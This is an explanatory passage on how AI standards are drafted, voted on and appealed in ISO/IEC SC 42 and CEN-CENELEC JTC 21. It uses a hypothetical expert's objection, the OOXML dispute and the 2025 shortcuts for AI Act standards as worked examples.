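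Suppose the working group has left out Ana's measurement. She takes her objection to the mirror committee at home, and if her colleagues agree with it, the national body submits a comment. The usual form has a row for each comment, with columns for the place in the text, the type of comment, the reason, the proposed change and the committee's answer. Ana's row might contain the following:

| Column | Entry |
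|---|---|
| Place | Clause 6.3, line 214 |
| Type | Technical |
| Reason | Reviewers often accept incorrect recommendations, so review alone does not show that the provider has controlled the risk. |
| Proposed change | Add: "The provider shall measure how often reviewers detect incorrect recommendations." |
| Answer | Accepted with modification: "should" instead of "shall", because methods are still developing. |

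The proposed change is often the most useful part, because the editor can put it straight into the draft. If Ana had written only that the clause was too weak, the editor would have had to guess what would satisfy her, or could have replied that there was nothing specific to act on.

The committee could also have accepted her wording as it stood or rejected it. Whatever it decides, it has to respond to every comment. The secretariat compiles the comments within four weeks of the deadline and proposes a meeting, a revised draft or a move to the enquiry stage. If the secretariat proposes to go ahead without a meeting, it must record what was done about each comment, and any two P-members that disagree can force a meeting. The Directives don't specify how detailed an answer has to be, and nobody has to cite evidence for a rejection.

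National bodies are expected to raise serious objections in writing and in good time. The previous edition of the Directives (ISO/IEC, 2024) called it counter-productive to present substantial comments at a meeting, because the other delegations cannot consult their colleagues at home.

JTC 21 has an extra step, the reconsideration request. The editor first writes and circulates a proposed answer to each comment, usually with a revised draft. Experts who disagree with an answer have until a set date to ask the working group to reconsider it, and the group then discusses these requests at a meeting. According to ETUC, the editor's answers for the standard on the skills of AI ethicists came out on 13 January 2026, requests were due by 10 February, and the group planned to discuss them on 12 February.

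This saves the group from discussing hundreds of comments that nobody is still arguing about. It also gives the editor a lot of influence, because an answer that no one challenges normally stands. In JTC 21, Ana would have to find the word "should" in a table that could be very long, file a request and defend it at the meeting. In SC 42, she could raise the point again in the working group or ask her national body to repeat the comment on the next committee draft.

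The timetable can be tight. For JTC 21's draft on accuracy and robustness, experts could file requests until 27 January 2026, and the group met to review them on 28 and 30 January, which left less than a day to study a last-minute request before the first meeting. According to ETUC, the workload is so heavy that the committee published a health and safety paper in March 2025 with tips on managing stress. Experts may therefore drop an objection because they have run out of time, even if the answer hasn't persuaded them.

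### When somebody keeps objecting

Suppose SC 42 keeps "should", but Ana's national body still wants "shall". Two other national bodies and Consumers International agree with Ana's. The committee needs consensus to move to the enquiry stage, so the chair has to decide whether their objection is sustained opposition.

Under the Directives, opposition counts as sustained only if the objectors expressed their view at a meeting with minutes, maintained it, and make up an important part of the "concerned interest", and if their view is incompatible with the committee's consensus. Objections made only in private emails or conversations don't count. The committee's leadership decides case by case what the concerned interests are. The definition of consensus also requires the issue to be "substantial", but there is no separate test for this, so it is a matter of judgement too.

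In Ana's case, the chair could reasonably decide either way. Three national bodies are a small part of a committee with 51 P-members. But if Consumers International is the only organisation taking part that speaks for consumers, and the standard is meant to protect job applicants, its objection might represent an important interest by itself.

If the chair decides the opposition isn't sustained, the leadership records it and carries on with the draft. If the chair decides it is, the leadership has to try in good faith to resolve it. The chair might offer Ana's side a compromise, such as requiring providers to document their reasons for relying on human review. But sustained opposition is not a veto under ISO/IEC rules, so if the attempt fails, or if a solution would break the agreement on the rest of the document, the leadership can record the opposition and continue. If consensus on a revised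 draft is unclear, a two-thirds majority of the P-members voting may be enough to send it to enquiry. Objectors can still appeal.

Ana's objection could therefore end with the same text whichever way the chair decides. If the chair finds sustained opposition, she gains a serious attempt to accommodate her. That may help her a lot, since a chair who wants to meet a deadline will often prefer a small concession to a long argument. But the test depends on who is objecting and for how long, so the chair never has to decide whether Ana is right about automation bias.

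All of this gives the people in charge a lot of discretion, including the convenors who lead working groups, which are supposed to operate by consensus. Convenors must act in "a purely international capacity" and put aside their national position, but that rule does not mention their employer's position. This seems like an important omission in a committee where many of the convenors work for technology companies.

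Giving the leadership this much discretion makes sense because otherwise any determined member, such as a company that disliked a safety requirement, could block a draft simply by refusing to agree. The drawback is that the outcome can depend on how patient and fair-minded the chair is.

### The risk management draft

The European standard on AI risk management, prEN 18228, is the best public example of how this works in JTC 21. Work on it began in April 2024, according to DIN's project record, *AI Risk Management*. The project belongs to the working group on operational aspects.

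The group sent the Commission a provisional draft in February 2025 and received a preliminary assessment. In April it helped gather more views at a workshop with civil society representatives. JTC 21 held an internal ballot in June. ETUC's task force on AI standards met on 13 June to agree its comments. Overall, the draft received a "substantial number" of comments, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*.

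The group spent the autumn going through reconsideration requests clause by clause. By November it had finished with the definitions and the general requirements for a risk management system, and was working on the risk management process. In December, ETUC put the total at more than 400 requests. That is more than two for each of the 195 people eligible for JTC 21's participant survey that spring, most of whom probably weren't following this draft closely. The group finished the text in December and sent it to the Commission.

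The public record shows several issues the group had to settle, including whom the standard should apply to. The group was still reviewing the scope to clarify this in December 2025, and a revised scope was awaiting approval in February 2026. The version that went to Public Enquiry applies to organisations of any size that provide AI systems.

Another question was whose risks the draft should cover. Critics in JTC 21 had objected to ISO's focus on risks to organisations, and on this point they got what they wanted. The draft's scope now explicitly excludes "managing risk faced by organizations", and ISO 31000, ISO's general standard on risk management, appears only in an informative annex.

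Fundamental rights were harder to fit into the draft, which builds on methods from product safety. Those methods define risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the draft takes some of its vocabulary from the standard for medical devices. An engineer can estimate how often an infusion pump will fail, but it is much less clear how to estimate the chance that a hiring system will violate somebody's right to equal treatment, or how high that chance can be before it becomes unacceptable.

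In October 2025, while the group was working on the requests, the consumer organisation ANEC presented a checklist for judging whether AI standards adequately protect fundamental rights. The process required in the enquiry draft's main text covers these rights as well as health and safety. But the detailed advice, including how to decide which interferences with rights are acceptable, is in an informative annex. A provider must set criteria for acceptable risk but need not follow that advice.

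The draft also leaves the most difficult number, the acceptable level of risk, to providers. Providers must establish "objective criteria for risk acceptability", but CEN-CENELEC do not specify any acceptable levels. This makes sense because the standard has to cover both exam grading and border control, and no single level would suit both. It also means that members could agree on the text without agreeing on how much risk is acceptable.

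Contributors had also submitted material for a risk catalogue, but the group set it aside to finish the main standard sooner and planned to return to it in 2026. For now, providers have to identify the hazards of their own systems, with an informative annex of examples to help them. A list of JTC 21's projects on Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's public website on quality and standards, includes a planned technical report called "Check List for AI Risks Management", which may be the catalogue under another name. If so, it will contain no requirements, and a provider that overlooks a listed risk will not have broken the standard by doing so.

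There is only limited evidence that the whole draft is a series of compromises of this kind, because JTC 21's working documents are confidential and drafts become public only at the enquiry stage. Outsiders can see that the advice on fundamental rights is in an informative annex, but not whether anyone proposed making it binding, who opposed that or what reasons they gave. They also can't see how many of the 400 requests succeeded. Those requests may have varied widely in importance, from whether a provider can ever justify a risk to someone's rights to corrections of punctuation.

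Most public information about the dispute comes from the inclusiveness newsletter, for which ETUC provides the secretariat. JTC 21's own task group reviews the contents, which should catch factual errors, but ETUC also submitted comments on the draft. The newsletter's writers also have to respect the confidentiality rules, so they can report that the group has finished with Clause 4, for example, but not what people said about it.

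The Public Enquiry gave people outside the group a chance to reopen these questions. BSI, the British national body, released the draft for comment on 7 May 2026 (*BS EN 18228 AI Risk Management*, 2026). In Germany, the comment period for the bilingual version, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), ran from 11 September to 11 November.

The same working group had already learned that agreement among its own experts might not last. On 14 October 2025 it unanimously agreed on the text of its other major draft, the standard on quality management. By the time the Public Enquiry closed in January, the draft had received 1,288 comments and too little support from the national bodies. The editor prepared an answer to each comment, and the group set aside five days in London in March to discuss requests to reconsider those answers.

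## Votes, thresholds and appeals

Once a draft goes to the national bodies for a vote, the chair no longer has to judge whether an objection is substantial or who represents an important interest. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, sustained opposition doesn't apply to national votes on drafts. National bodies vote for, vote against or abstain, and the result depends on the count. SC 42 and JTC 21 count votes differently, so a draft with the same pattern of support can pass in one and fail in the other.

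### How SC 42 counts votes

A Draft International Standard goes to every national body in ISO and IEC for a 12-week vote. P-members of SC 42 have to take part, although they can abstain. If a P-member misses the vote and doesn't respond satisfactorily to a reminder within four weeks, it becomes an O-member. O-members and national bodies that have not joined SC 42 can also vote.

The draft has to meet two conditions:

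1. At least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour.
2. No more than a quarter of all the votes cast are negative.

Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count towards either condition. If it is unclear whether a national body's comments are technical, the committee manager has two weeks to contact the body, and the management board deals with any remaining disagreement.

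Suppose 30 P-members vote on the standard for recruitment systems, 20 in favour and 10 against, and nobody else votes. The draft meets the first condition, with exactly two-thirds in favour, but it fails because the 10 negative votes are 33% of the total, above the 25% limit. If 12 O-members also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 24% (10 of 42) and the draft passes, even though no P-member has changed its vote. Ten O-members would have been enough, because 10 of 40 is exactly 25%, which is allowed.

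Those O-members need not have sent an expert to the working group or read the earlier drafts. They can also defeat a draft that most P-members support. If P-members vote 25 to 5 in favour and eight O-members vote against, 34% of the votes are negative.

When only P-members vote, the second condition is harder to meet, so the draft needs the support of three-quarters of them. In a committee with 51 P-members, 13 could defeat a draft that the other 38 supported.

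Abstentions can also change the result. If four of the 10 opponents in the first example had abstained, the vote would have been 20 to 6 and the draft would have passed with a negative share of 23%. The same would have happened if those four had voted against it without giving technical reasons. ISO/IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they lack expert input or can't agree on a national position. This is sensible for a country with no experts on automation bias, for example, but when many experts are unsure about a question, the countries that feel most certain may decide the result.

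### What a vote can still change

Ana's national body still wants "shall measure" instead of "should measure". It can vote against the draft and explain why, or vote in favour and give the same reasons in a comment. It can't make a vote in favour conditional on the change.

A comment carries more weight when it accompanies a negative vote, because the committee must make every attempt to resolve negative votes. The secretariat must report the result and its response to each comment within 12 weeks. If at least two P-members disagree with what the chair decides to do next, the committee must discuss the draft at a meeting.

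However, a committee that is close to its deadline has a reason to leave Ana's comment for the next edition. If the draft passes without technical changes, it goes straight to publication. If the committee accepts even one, such as turning "should" into "shall", the draft needs another vote. Circulating a Final Draft International Standard can take up to 12 weeks, and the vote on it takes six.

The final vote has the same two thresholds, but national bodies can no longer change the technical content. The committee keeps their comments for its next review, which may be up to five years after publication, although the committee can start a revision sooner. A national body that objects to a single sentence has to accept or reject the whole document. Most will probably accept it, given how much work has gone into it by then.

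If a draft fails its first vote, the committee can revise the text and hold a new eight-week vote, return to the committee draft stage, try to publish a technical specification or cancel the project. It has similar options if the final vote fails.

### The European formulas

CEN and CENELEC run JTC 21 together but count votes differently. One of them leads on each standard, and its vote-counting formula applies, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026). The committee's work programme lists which one leads.

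| | SC 42 | JTC 21, if CEN leads | JTC 21, if CENELEC leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support among members | Two-thirds of P-members voting | 55% of members voting | More than half of members voting |
| Second condition | No more than 25% of all votes are negative | Members in favour represent at least 65% of the population of the countries voting | At least 71% of weighted votes are in favour |
| Length of first vote | 12 weeks | 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks in advance | 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks in advance |
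| Length of final vote | 6 weeks | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

CENELEC's weights range from 3 for Iceland and Malta to 29 for the largest countries. For EU members, they are the Treaty of Nice weights that governments once used for votes in the Council of the EU. CEN's percentages match the Council's current rule for a qualified majority, so older papers that describe European standards bodies as using Nice weights are out of date about CEN but still right about CENELEC.

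The difference matters most for Germany, which has 83.5 million people. In CENELEC its vote has the same weight as that of Italy, which has 59 million, but in CEN it has over 40% more.

Abstentions don't count in either organisation. A member that votes against a draft must give reasons. If the standard passes with the support of the membership as a whole, every member must adopt it as a national standard, including those that voted against it. ISO and IEC members, by contrast, can choose whether to adopt an International Standard.

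In Europe, a technical specification has to meet the same voting thresholds as a full standard, so a minority large enough to block a standard can also block a specification unless some of its members change their votes. Some may do so, because a specification needs no Public Enquiry and countries can keep national standards that conflict with it.

### Who decides on the Commission's requests

Five of the 34 countries in CEN and CENELEC are outside the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein: the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia. These five account for 27% of the population CEN uses to weight votes, so they could have a large influence on standards that support EU law.

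Regulation 2022/2480, which amended the EU's standardisation law in December 2022, reserves certain decisions for representatives of the national standards bodies that EU law recognises. These decisions, listed in CEN-CENELEC's *Voting policy*, are whether to accept a standardisation request, start the projects it needs, and adopt, revise or withdraw the resulting standards. The amendment also affected ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, where companies are members and vote directly. CEN and CENELEC already voted by country, but they had to change how they treated countries outside the EEA.

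For work that the Commission has requested, they now count every ballot twice, once for all 34 members and once for the 29 members from the EEA:

| All members | EEA members | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | CEN or CENELEC adopts the standard, and every member must implement it |
| Fail | Pass | CEN or CENELEC adopts the standard, but members outside the EEA must implement it only if they voted in favour |
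| Pass | Fail | The Technical Board discusses it; if there is no consensus, EEA members decide by a weighted vote |
| Fail | Fail | The draft fails |

For other European standards, the second count takes place only if the draft fails among all members, so EEA members can use it to pass a draft that failed but not to block one that passed. For an AI Act standard, they can use it to do either.

Suppose CEN leads on an AI Act standard, and Germany, the UK and Türkiye vote against it while every other member votes in favour. The supporters have 62% of the total population, so the draft fails the first count. But they have 82% of the EEA's population, so CEN adopts it. Germany has to implement the standard, but the UK and Türkiye don't.

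### Building a blocking minority

To block an AI Act standard in CEN on population, opponents need more than 35% of the population of the EEA countries voting. Germany and France together have 33.3%, which isn't quite enough. They need a third country, and Austria, with 9.2 million people, is the smallest that would do. In CENELEC they would need Italy as well. The following table shows the share of the weighted EEA vote that would remain in favour if every EEA member voted:

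| Countries voting against | In favour if CEN leads (65% needed) | In favour if CENELEC leads (71% needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and France | 66.7% (passes) | 82.6% (passes) |
| Germany, France and Austria | 64.7% (fails) | 79.6% (passes) |
| Germany, France and Italy | 53.7% (fails) | 73.9% (passes) |
| Germany, France, Italy and Austria | 51.7% (fails) | 70.9% (fails) |

The choice of lead organisation could therefore decide a close vote. JTC 21 can change the lead by a simple majority if it thinks the content of a standard belongs with the other organisation. A change made just before a vote the majority expected to lose would presumably be hard to justify.

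Small countries can block a draft in CEN if enough of them vote against it. If all 29 EEA members vote, 16 must vote in favour to reach the required 55%, so any 14 can block it. The 14 least populous, from Iceland up to Denmark, have less than 10% of the EEA's population.

If Italy abstains, its population drops out of the calculation, and the share held by Germany and France rises from 33% to 38%. The two countries could then block the draft without Austria.

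In the Austrian example, the draft would still pass among all 34 members, with countries representing 74% of the population in favour. CEN would then adopt it if it weren't an AI Act standard, but because it is, the Technical Board would have to discuss it, giving both sides a last chance to compromise. If they couldn't, the same three countries could probably block it again in the final vote of EEA members.

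A blocking minority at the first Public Enquiry only delays a draft. The committee reviews the comments and can then put a revised text to the Formal Vote or hold a second Public Enquiry. If the second enquiry still shows no consensus, the committee can't hold a third and must either drop the project or consider publishing a different kind of document. If the Formal Vote fails, the Technical Board decides what to do.

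JTC 21's draft standard on quality management failed its Public Enquiry in January 2026 but was a published European Standard by October. Under the ordinary rules, the failure meant that the committee couldn't skip the Formal Vote, because skipping it requires a positive result with no technical changes. The defeat also strengthened the position of everyone who had submitted comments. The working group had been able to turn down a request and still expect to win, but now it had to persuade at least some of the countries that had voted against the draft.

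### Parallel votes

CEN and CENELEC can vote on adopting a draft international standard at the same time as the international vote. The Vienna Agreement provides for this between CEN and ISO, and the Frankfurt Agreement between CENELEC and IEC. European national bodies then vote on the same text twice. Germany's vote counts the same as Malta's in SC 42, but CEN weights votes by population, and Germany's vote there represents about 145 times as many people as Malta's.

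SC 42 and CEN votes on the same draft can have different results. Suppose 35 P-members vote on an SC 42 draft and only Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland oppose it. The draft passes easily, with 86% in favour and 14% against. In CEN, those five countries have 47% of the population of all members and 65% of the EEA's, so the draft fails on both measures even if every other European member supports it. SC 42 could publish the standard, but CEN could not adopt that text as a European Standard on the basis of that vote.

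An objector from a large European country may have much more influence over the European version than over the international one. If SC 42's members want a single text for both, they have a reason to deal with German or French objections that they could outvote in their own ballot. Countries such as the United States and China can shape the text in SC 42, but they have no vote in CEN or CENELEC and have to rely on European members to get it approved there.

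### How to appeal

Suppose SC 42 approves the recruitment standard with "should", and Ana's national body still thinks the committee treated its objection unfairly. It can appeal within eight weeks of the decision. There are up to three steps:

1. It appeals to JTC 1, SC 42's parent committee. JTC 1 informs its P-members and decides by correspondence or at a meeting.
2. If JTC 1 supports SC 42, the national body can appeal to the technical management level of ISO and IEC. The chief executive passes the appeal on within four weeks, and the management board takes it up at its next meeting, where both sides can present their arguments online.
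3. It can appeal against that decision to the council level, which has 12 weeks to give a final ruling.

A P-member can appeal on the grounds that the committee broke the rules, or that its action or inaction was against the interests of international trade or of public factors such as safety, health or the environment. Appeals can be about technical matters, but an appeal against a decision on a proposal or draft must also raise a question of principle or show that the content could damage the reputation of ISO or IEC.

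This makes Ana's case difficult. If the committee never responded to her national body's comment, it broke a clear rule. But if she objects only to the chair's finding that there was no sustained opposition, her case is much weaker, because the rules leave that judgement to the leadership. She could argue that presenting human review as a safeguard, without evidence that it works, raises a question of principle. JTC 1 could reasonably answer that this is an ordinary technical disagreement, which the ballot has settled.

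Consumers International, which supported her objection, can't appeal in its own name because only national bodies have that right. The committee continues its work during an appeal, up to and including the final vote, so the standard may be approved before anyone rules on the complaint.

In Europe, the Technical Board rules on appeals. If someone appeals after a successful Formal Vote, the board cannot simply note that the standard has passed. Each member has a delegate on the board, so an appellant has to convince representatives of many of the same national bodies that approved the draft. The detailed appeals policy is in a separate part of the CEN-CENELEC regulations.

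### The Office Open XML dispute

The best-known test of these rules in JTC 1 was over Office Open XML, a file format Microsoft had developed for text documents, spreadsheets and presentations. ISO already had a standard for the same purpose, the Open Document Format, which Google and others supported. A lot of money was at stake because ISO's approval was likely to help Microsoft win public-sector contracts, as Internet News' *ISO Dissenters Fire Back at Microsoft Decision* (2008) noted.

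Ecma International, an industry standards body, submitted the format to JTC 1 through a "fast track" for existing documents, so national bodies voted on a finished text without first developing it through the normal committee stages.

The first ballot lasted five months and closed on 2 September 2007. It was open to national bodies from 104 countries, of which 41 were P-members of JTC 1, according to an ISO press release reproduced in Cover Pages' *Vote Closes on Draft ISO/IEC DIS 29500 Standard* (2007). The thresholds were the same as today's. The draft missed both, as Microsoft's *Voting on DIS 29500* acknowledged:

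| | Needed | First ballot, 2007 | Second result, 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-member votes in favour | At least 66.7% | 53% | 75% |
| Negative share of all votes | No more than 25% | 26% | 14% |

Nearly half of the P-members that voted opposed the draft, but only about a quarter of all voters did, so the other countries that voted must have supported it by a wide margin. Their support almost got the draft past the second condition but couldn't help with the first, which counts only P-members' votes.

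National bodies had submitted their technical concerns as comments. JTC 1 scheduled a ballot resolution meeting for 25 to 29 February 2008 to deal with them, according to Google (2007), which opposed the draft. Quality Digest reported that national bodies had 30 days after the meeting to change their votes. Enough did for the draft to pass both tests comfortably.

ISO (2008) attributed the new result to the revisions, which it said had led national bodies to withdraw their negative votes or change them to positive ones. This is plausible, since the meeting did address their comments. But the percentages aren't enough to tell whether each country was persuaded by a better text or changed its vote for another reason. A country could also improve both percentages without supporting the draft, by moving from a negative vote to an abstention.

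Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. Linux Magazine's *Microsoft Succeeds* said their complaints were partly about the fast-track procedure and called the protest unique in ISO's history. The heads of ISO and IEC recommended dismissing the appeals. ITWeb reported that Andrew Rens, a fellow at the Shuttleworth Foundation, thought this could destroy ISO's credibility.

The appeals then went to the management boards of ISO and IEC. ISO's board received its voting form on 4 July 2008, and Groklaw (2008) published a copy. The boards had to choose between taking an appeal no further and setting up a conciliation panel to consider it, according to *Detailed IEC Voting Results on OOXML Appeals*. They did not have to decide whether the four countries were right. The rules required two-thirds of the boards' members to support a panel, and none of the appeals reached that threshold. ISO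 announced the result on 15 August and cleared the standard for publication, according to the press release in *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008).

The appeals therefore failed for lack of votes, before any panel could examine them. Countries that had just lost a ballot had to win a large majority on boards made up of other members, which was very difficult. This left some of them angry, and by early September six national members were publicly questioning ISO's relevance.

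A similar dispute would go differently today, because the current Directives don't require an appellant to win a two-thirds vote before the management board hears its arguments. They also replace JTC 1's old procedures with an "adoption process" for documents that outside organisations have already published.

Under this process, two-thirds of the P-members voting must first agree to consider the document. All national bodies then vote on it under the usual thresholds. If the document fails, or if it passes but needs immediate technical changes, the adoption ends unless the submission form allowed it to continue through the normal drafting process. Members can no longer revise a failed document at a single meeting and then change their original votes so that it passes.

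SC 42 could use the adoption process for AI tests. MLCommons, the benchmarking consortium, is a Category A liaison, so it could propose one of its published benchmarks as an International Standard. If enough P-members agreed to consider it, the benchmark would go to a vote of national bodies without an SC 42 working group drafting any of it. An expert who thought it measured the wrong thing would have to persuade national bodies to vote against it, or convince the committee that it needed immediate changes.

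## Shortening the procedure to meet the AI Act's deadlines

In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC decided that JTC 21 could publish standards for the AI Act after a positive Public Enquiry, without the Formal Vote that normally follows. By then the committee had missed its original deadline of April 2025, and none of the standards written specifically for the Act had reached Public Enquiry.

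### Why the standards were late

In May 2023 the Commission requested the standards by April 2025, which left 23 months for documents that normally take three to five years. The EU published the final text of the Act only in July 2024, nine months before the deadline. CEN-CENELEC began the risk management project in April 2024. The two votes take 20 weeks, so its experts would have had about seven months for everything else.

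In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC said that the work would run into 2026 (Kroet, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). That month, ETUC still expected drafts to go out for public comment one after another over the summer, but the first was not ready until October.

People close to the work gave different reasons for the delay. In a Substack post, adamleonsmith cited the complexity of the standards, the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory. He added that the Commission was asking for standards in areas with "no existing state of the art". Commission officials mostly blamed a shortage of technical experts.

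Some evidence supports each explanation. Members were still settling the scopes of the trustworthiness and risk management drafts months after the standards were due. The project on datasets was short of contributors. The drafts on datasets and bias, two topics on which researchers still disagree about what to measure, were also among the slowest.

The first standard JTC 21 finished was on quality management, a subject on which companies and auditors have decades of experience. This may be because the committee was slowest where the science was least settled. A shortage of experts would explain it equally well, because a quality management standard needs fewer people who know how to test an AI system. Disagreement alone explains it less well, because members disagreed a lot about the quality management draft and still finished it first.

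Standards are often late outside AI too. The revision of the European cement standard has gone on for over a decade, as adamleonsmith noted, and AI is presumably harder to standardise than cement.

### What the boards changed

On 30 September 2025, the boards adopted a pause on new projects outside the Commission's request, so a dissenter could no longer start a separate project on a neglected risk. According to ETUC, the boards acknowledged that some of the proposals met real market needs. The pause did not apply to SC 42, which by February 2026 had approved a new project on evaluating large language models. A dissenter could take an idea to SC 42, but the resulting standard would count under the AI Act only if JTC 21 adopted it and the Commission cited it.

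At their meeting on 14–16 October, the boards adopted two more measures, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. That target was still later than August 2026, when the first rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply.

One measure allowed JTC 21 to skip the Formal Vote after a positive Public Enquiry. The ordinary rules already allow this for an unchanged draft, but the boards added a plan for handling the comments. CEN-CENELEC said that JTC 21 would address them in the next version of the standard, which it would begin preparing immediately after the current one was published.

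Suppose JTC 21 were writing the standard for recruitment systems, and Ana's national body supported everything in the draft except the words "should measure", which it wanted changed to "shall measure". Ordinarily, it could vote for the draft at the Public Enquiry, request the change in a comment, and decide how to vote next after seeing the response. With the shortcut, voting for the draft would help to publish it with "should measure" unchanged. To get the change into the first version, the national body would have to vote against the whole draft and hope that enough other countries did the same.

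This gives national bodies with serious comments a reason to vote against drafts they could otherwise accept. The shortcut may therefore make a positive result less likely, which would defeat its purpose. Ana's national body could still appeal, but the appeal would go to the Technical Board, which approved the shortcut.

The boards' other October measure was to ask JTC 21 to set up a small group of "already-active experts" to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The group would then send each draft to the responsible working group "for information and final comments". This would give the working group a much weaker role than writing the text and having to agree on it. An expert outside the small group could still comment and lobby a national body before the Public Enquiry, but would no longer take part in choosing the structure and the default wording.

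Restricting the group to active experts makes sense if the aim is speed, but it favours people whose employers already pay for their time.

JTC 21 also tightened its own schedule. At the Copenhagen plenary in November, members saw a new timetable with strict time limits for resolving comments. According to ETUC, the editor of the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight circulated a revised text in December, and experts had until 4 January, over the Christmas holidays, to object to the answers to comments.

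### Objections and the boards' defence

*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a briefing by the international law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that the October measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. Some drafters thought the streamlined process was likely to seriously harm standardisation. Critics objected to the smaller drafting circle and the loss of procedural steps. ETUC also reported concerns among experts in the working groups. Neither CMS nor ETUC named the objectors or said how many there were, so it is unclear whether they were a large part of the committee or a few people.

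CEN-CENELEC defended the package as "exceptional and temporary". They said that they had consulted the Annex III organisations and that the Public Enquiry would remain open to all national members and stakeholders. The Commission supported the boards' decisions at the Copenhagen plenary.

The Public Enquiry is a real safeguard. The same national bodies vote in both ballots, so a second vote may add little if they are happy with the draft the first time. But most outsiders first get to read a draft during the Public Enquiry, and letting them comment is of limited use if nobody has to consider their comments until after publication.

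According to ETUC, the chair of JTC 21 worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account, but ETUC did not describe what the plan contained. The working groups seem to have kept more control than the boards' wording implied. The fast-tracked drafts dealt mainly with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to CMS. The trustworthiness drafts still went through internal ballots and reconsideration requests that winter, and the drafts on datasets and bias had an in-depth review at a three-day workshop in Delft in January. These steps may have resulted from the chair's plan, or the experts may simply have carried on as before.

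### The drafts in 2026

The table shows where the main drafts for the AI Act, except the one on accuracy and robustness, stood in early December 2026. It is based on the latest public records, some of which date from July or October.

| Draft | Subject | Public Enquiry | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Closed in January 2026; failed | Published in July 2026 after a Formal Vote |
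| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Began in May 2026 | No result announced; publication forecast for 30 March 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging; originally also transparency and human oversight | Began in May 2026 | No result announced; publication forecast for 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Began in May 2026 | No result announced |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | No date announced | In development |
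| prEN 18284 | Datasets | No date announced | In development |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | Planned for February 2026; no start announced | In development |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging, led by SC 42 | Closed in February 2026 | In development |

The quality management draft was the first that could have used the shortcut. According to ETUC, it failed the Public Enquiry on both the number of members in favour and the population they represented. Under CEN's formula, more than 45% of the members voting must have opposed it, so the opposition wasn't limited to a few large countries. CEN-CENELEC did not publish the members' reasons. Some may have voted against the draft because they expected the committee would otherwise set aside their comments, but there is no direct evidence of this.

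The draft then followed the ordinary procedure. The Formal Vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an entry in an online standards catalogue. That was 20 weeks after the Public Enquiry. If the vote lasted the usual eight weeks, the working group revised the text in about 12 weeks, despite the 1,288 comments.

The result was positive this time. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* emphasised that experts from the consumer organisation ANEC had contributed from the beginning. Its *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication at the end of July. The Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal in October, which the European Parliament's research service mistakenly gives as the publication date.

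The risk management draft took much longer to reach the public. The Commission had decided to assess each requested standard before its Public Enquiry, and about five months passed between the end of drafting and the start of the enquiry in May. National consultations ended at very different times, with Lithuania's closing on 14 July, almost four months before the one on the German translation.

The draft on logging, transparency and human oversight had a similar history. The committee had planned to start the Public Enquiry on 23 January, but the enquiry began on 28 May, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. By July, ILNAS listed separate parts for the three subjects. Splitting a draft can help with a dispute because members can finish the part they agree on while they argue about the rest.

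A disagreement with the Commission delayed the cybersecurity standard. After reviewing a working draft, the Commission listed the improvements needed before it could accept the text as a harmonised standard, and the drafting team carried out what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The new version was open for comment in Lithuania from 15 May to 14 July, according to the Lithuanian Standards Board's *prEN 18282* (2026).

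The drafts on bias and datasets were further behind. JTC 21 aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June 2026, and they were still in development in October. JTC 21 had also started a technical report to help companies prepare while they waited for the standards, but it hadn't published the report by July.

By late October, JTC 21 had published nothing on the list through the shortcut. The standards for risk management and logging are both forecast for 2027, so JTC 21 will miss the boards' target for at least those two unless it publishes them earlier than forecast.

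The catalogue records suggest that the shortcut has made little difference because most of the delay came before Public Enquiry. The drafts on risk management and logging were both due to enter the enquiry on 12 February 2025 but entered about 15 months late. Skipping the Formal Vote saves time only after the enquiry and, judging by the quality management standard, could have saved at most about 20 weeks. The small drafting group was better suited to the problem because drafting comes before the enquiry, but its drafts also ran late.

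### Where the disputes went

JTC 21 hasn't used the shortcut yet. The national bodies that rejected the quality management draft got a revised text and a second vote, as they would have under the old timetable.

If JTC 21 does use the shortened procedure, most unresolved technical disputes will go to the next version of the standard. The European Commission will address only some of them. It reviews the substance of a published standard to check that it is compatible with the Act, according to its *General FAQ*. If Ana argued that "should measure" was too weak to meet the Act's requirement for human oversight, the Commission could agree and refuse to cite the standard. But if the Act allowed either wording, the Commission would have no reason to choose between them, however good her evidence on automation bias was.

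The same applies to the acceptable level of risk, which the risk management draft leaves to providers. The Commission could decide that the Act requires more guidance, but if it accepts the draft as it is, the disagreement will remain.

Waiting for the next version would put Ana in a weaker position. Supporters of "should" now need enough votes to get the draft through, but after publication Ana would need enough votes to change it. By then, companies will have designed their products and audits around the existing wording, and many will oppose a change that makes them redo the work. If the Commission has cited the standard, providers that follow it will have the presumption of conformity in the meantime.

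The Commission's early assessments have done more to move decisions to Brussels than the shortcut has. In the cybersecurity case, its objections led to a major redraft before national bodies had voted or the public had seen the text. Early objections can save time, since a standard that the Commission won't cite is of little use for the AI Act. But they may also lead experts to give up a position because they expect the Commission to reject it, even though no one has shown that it is technically wrong.

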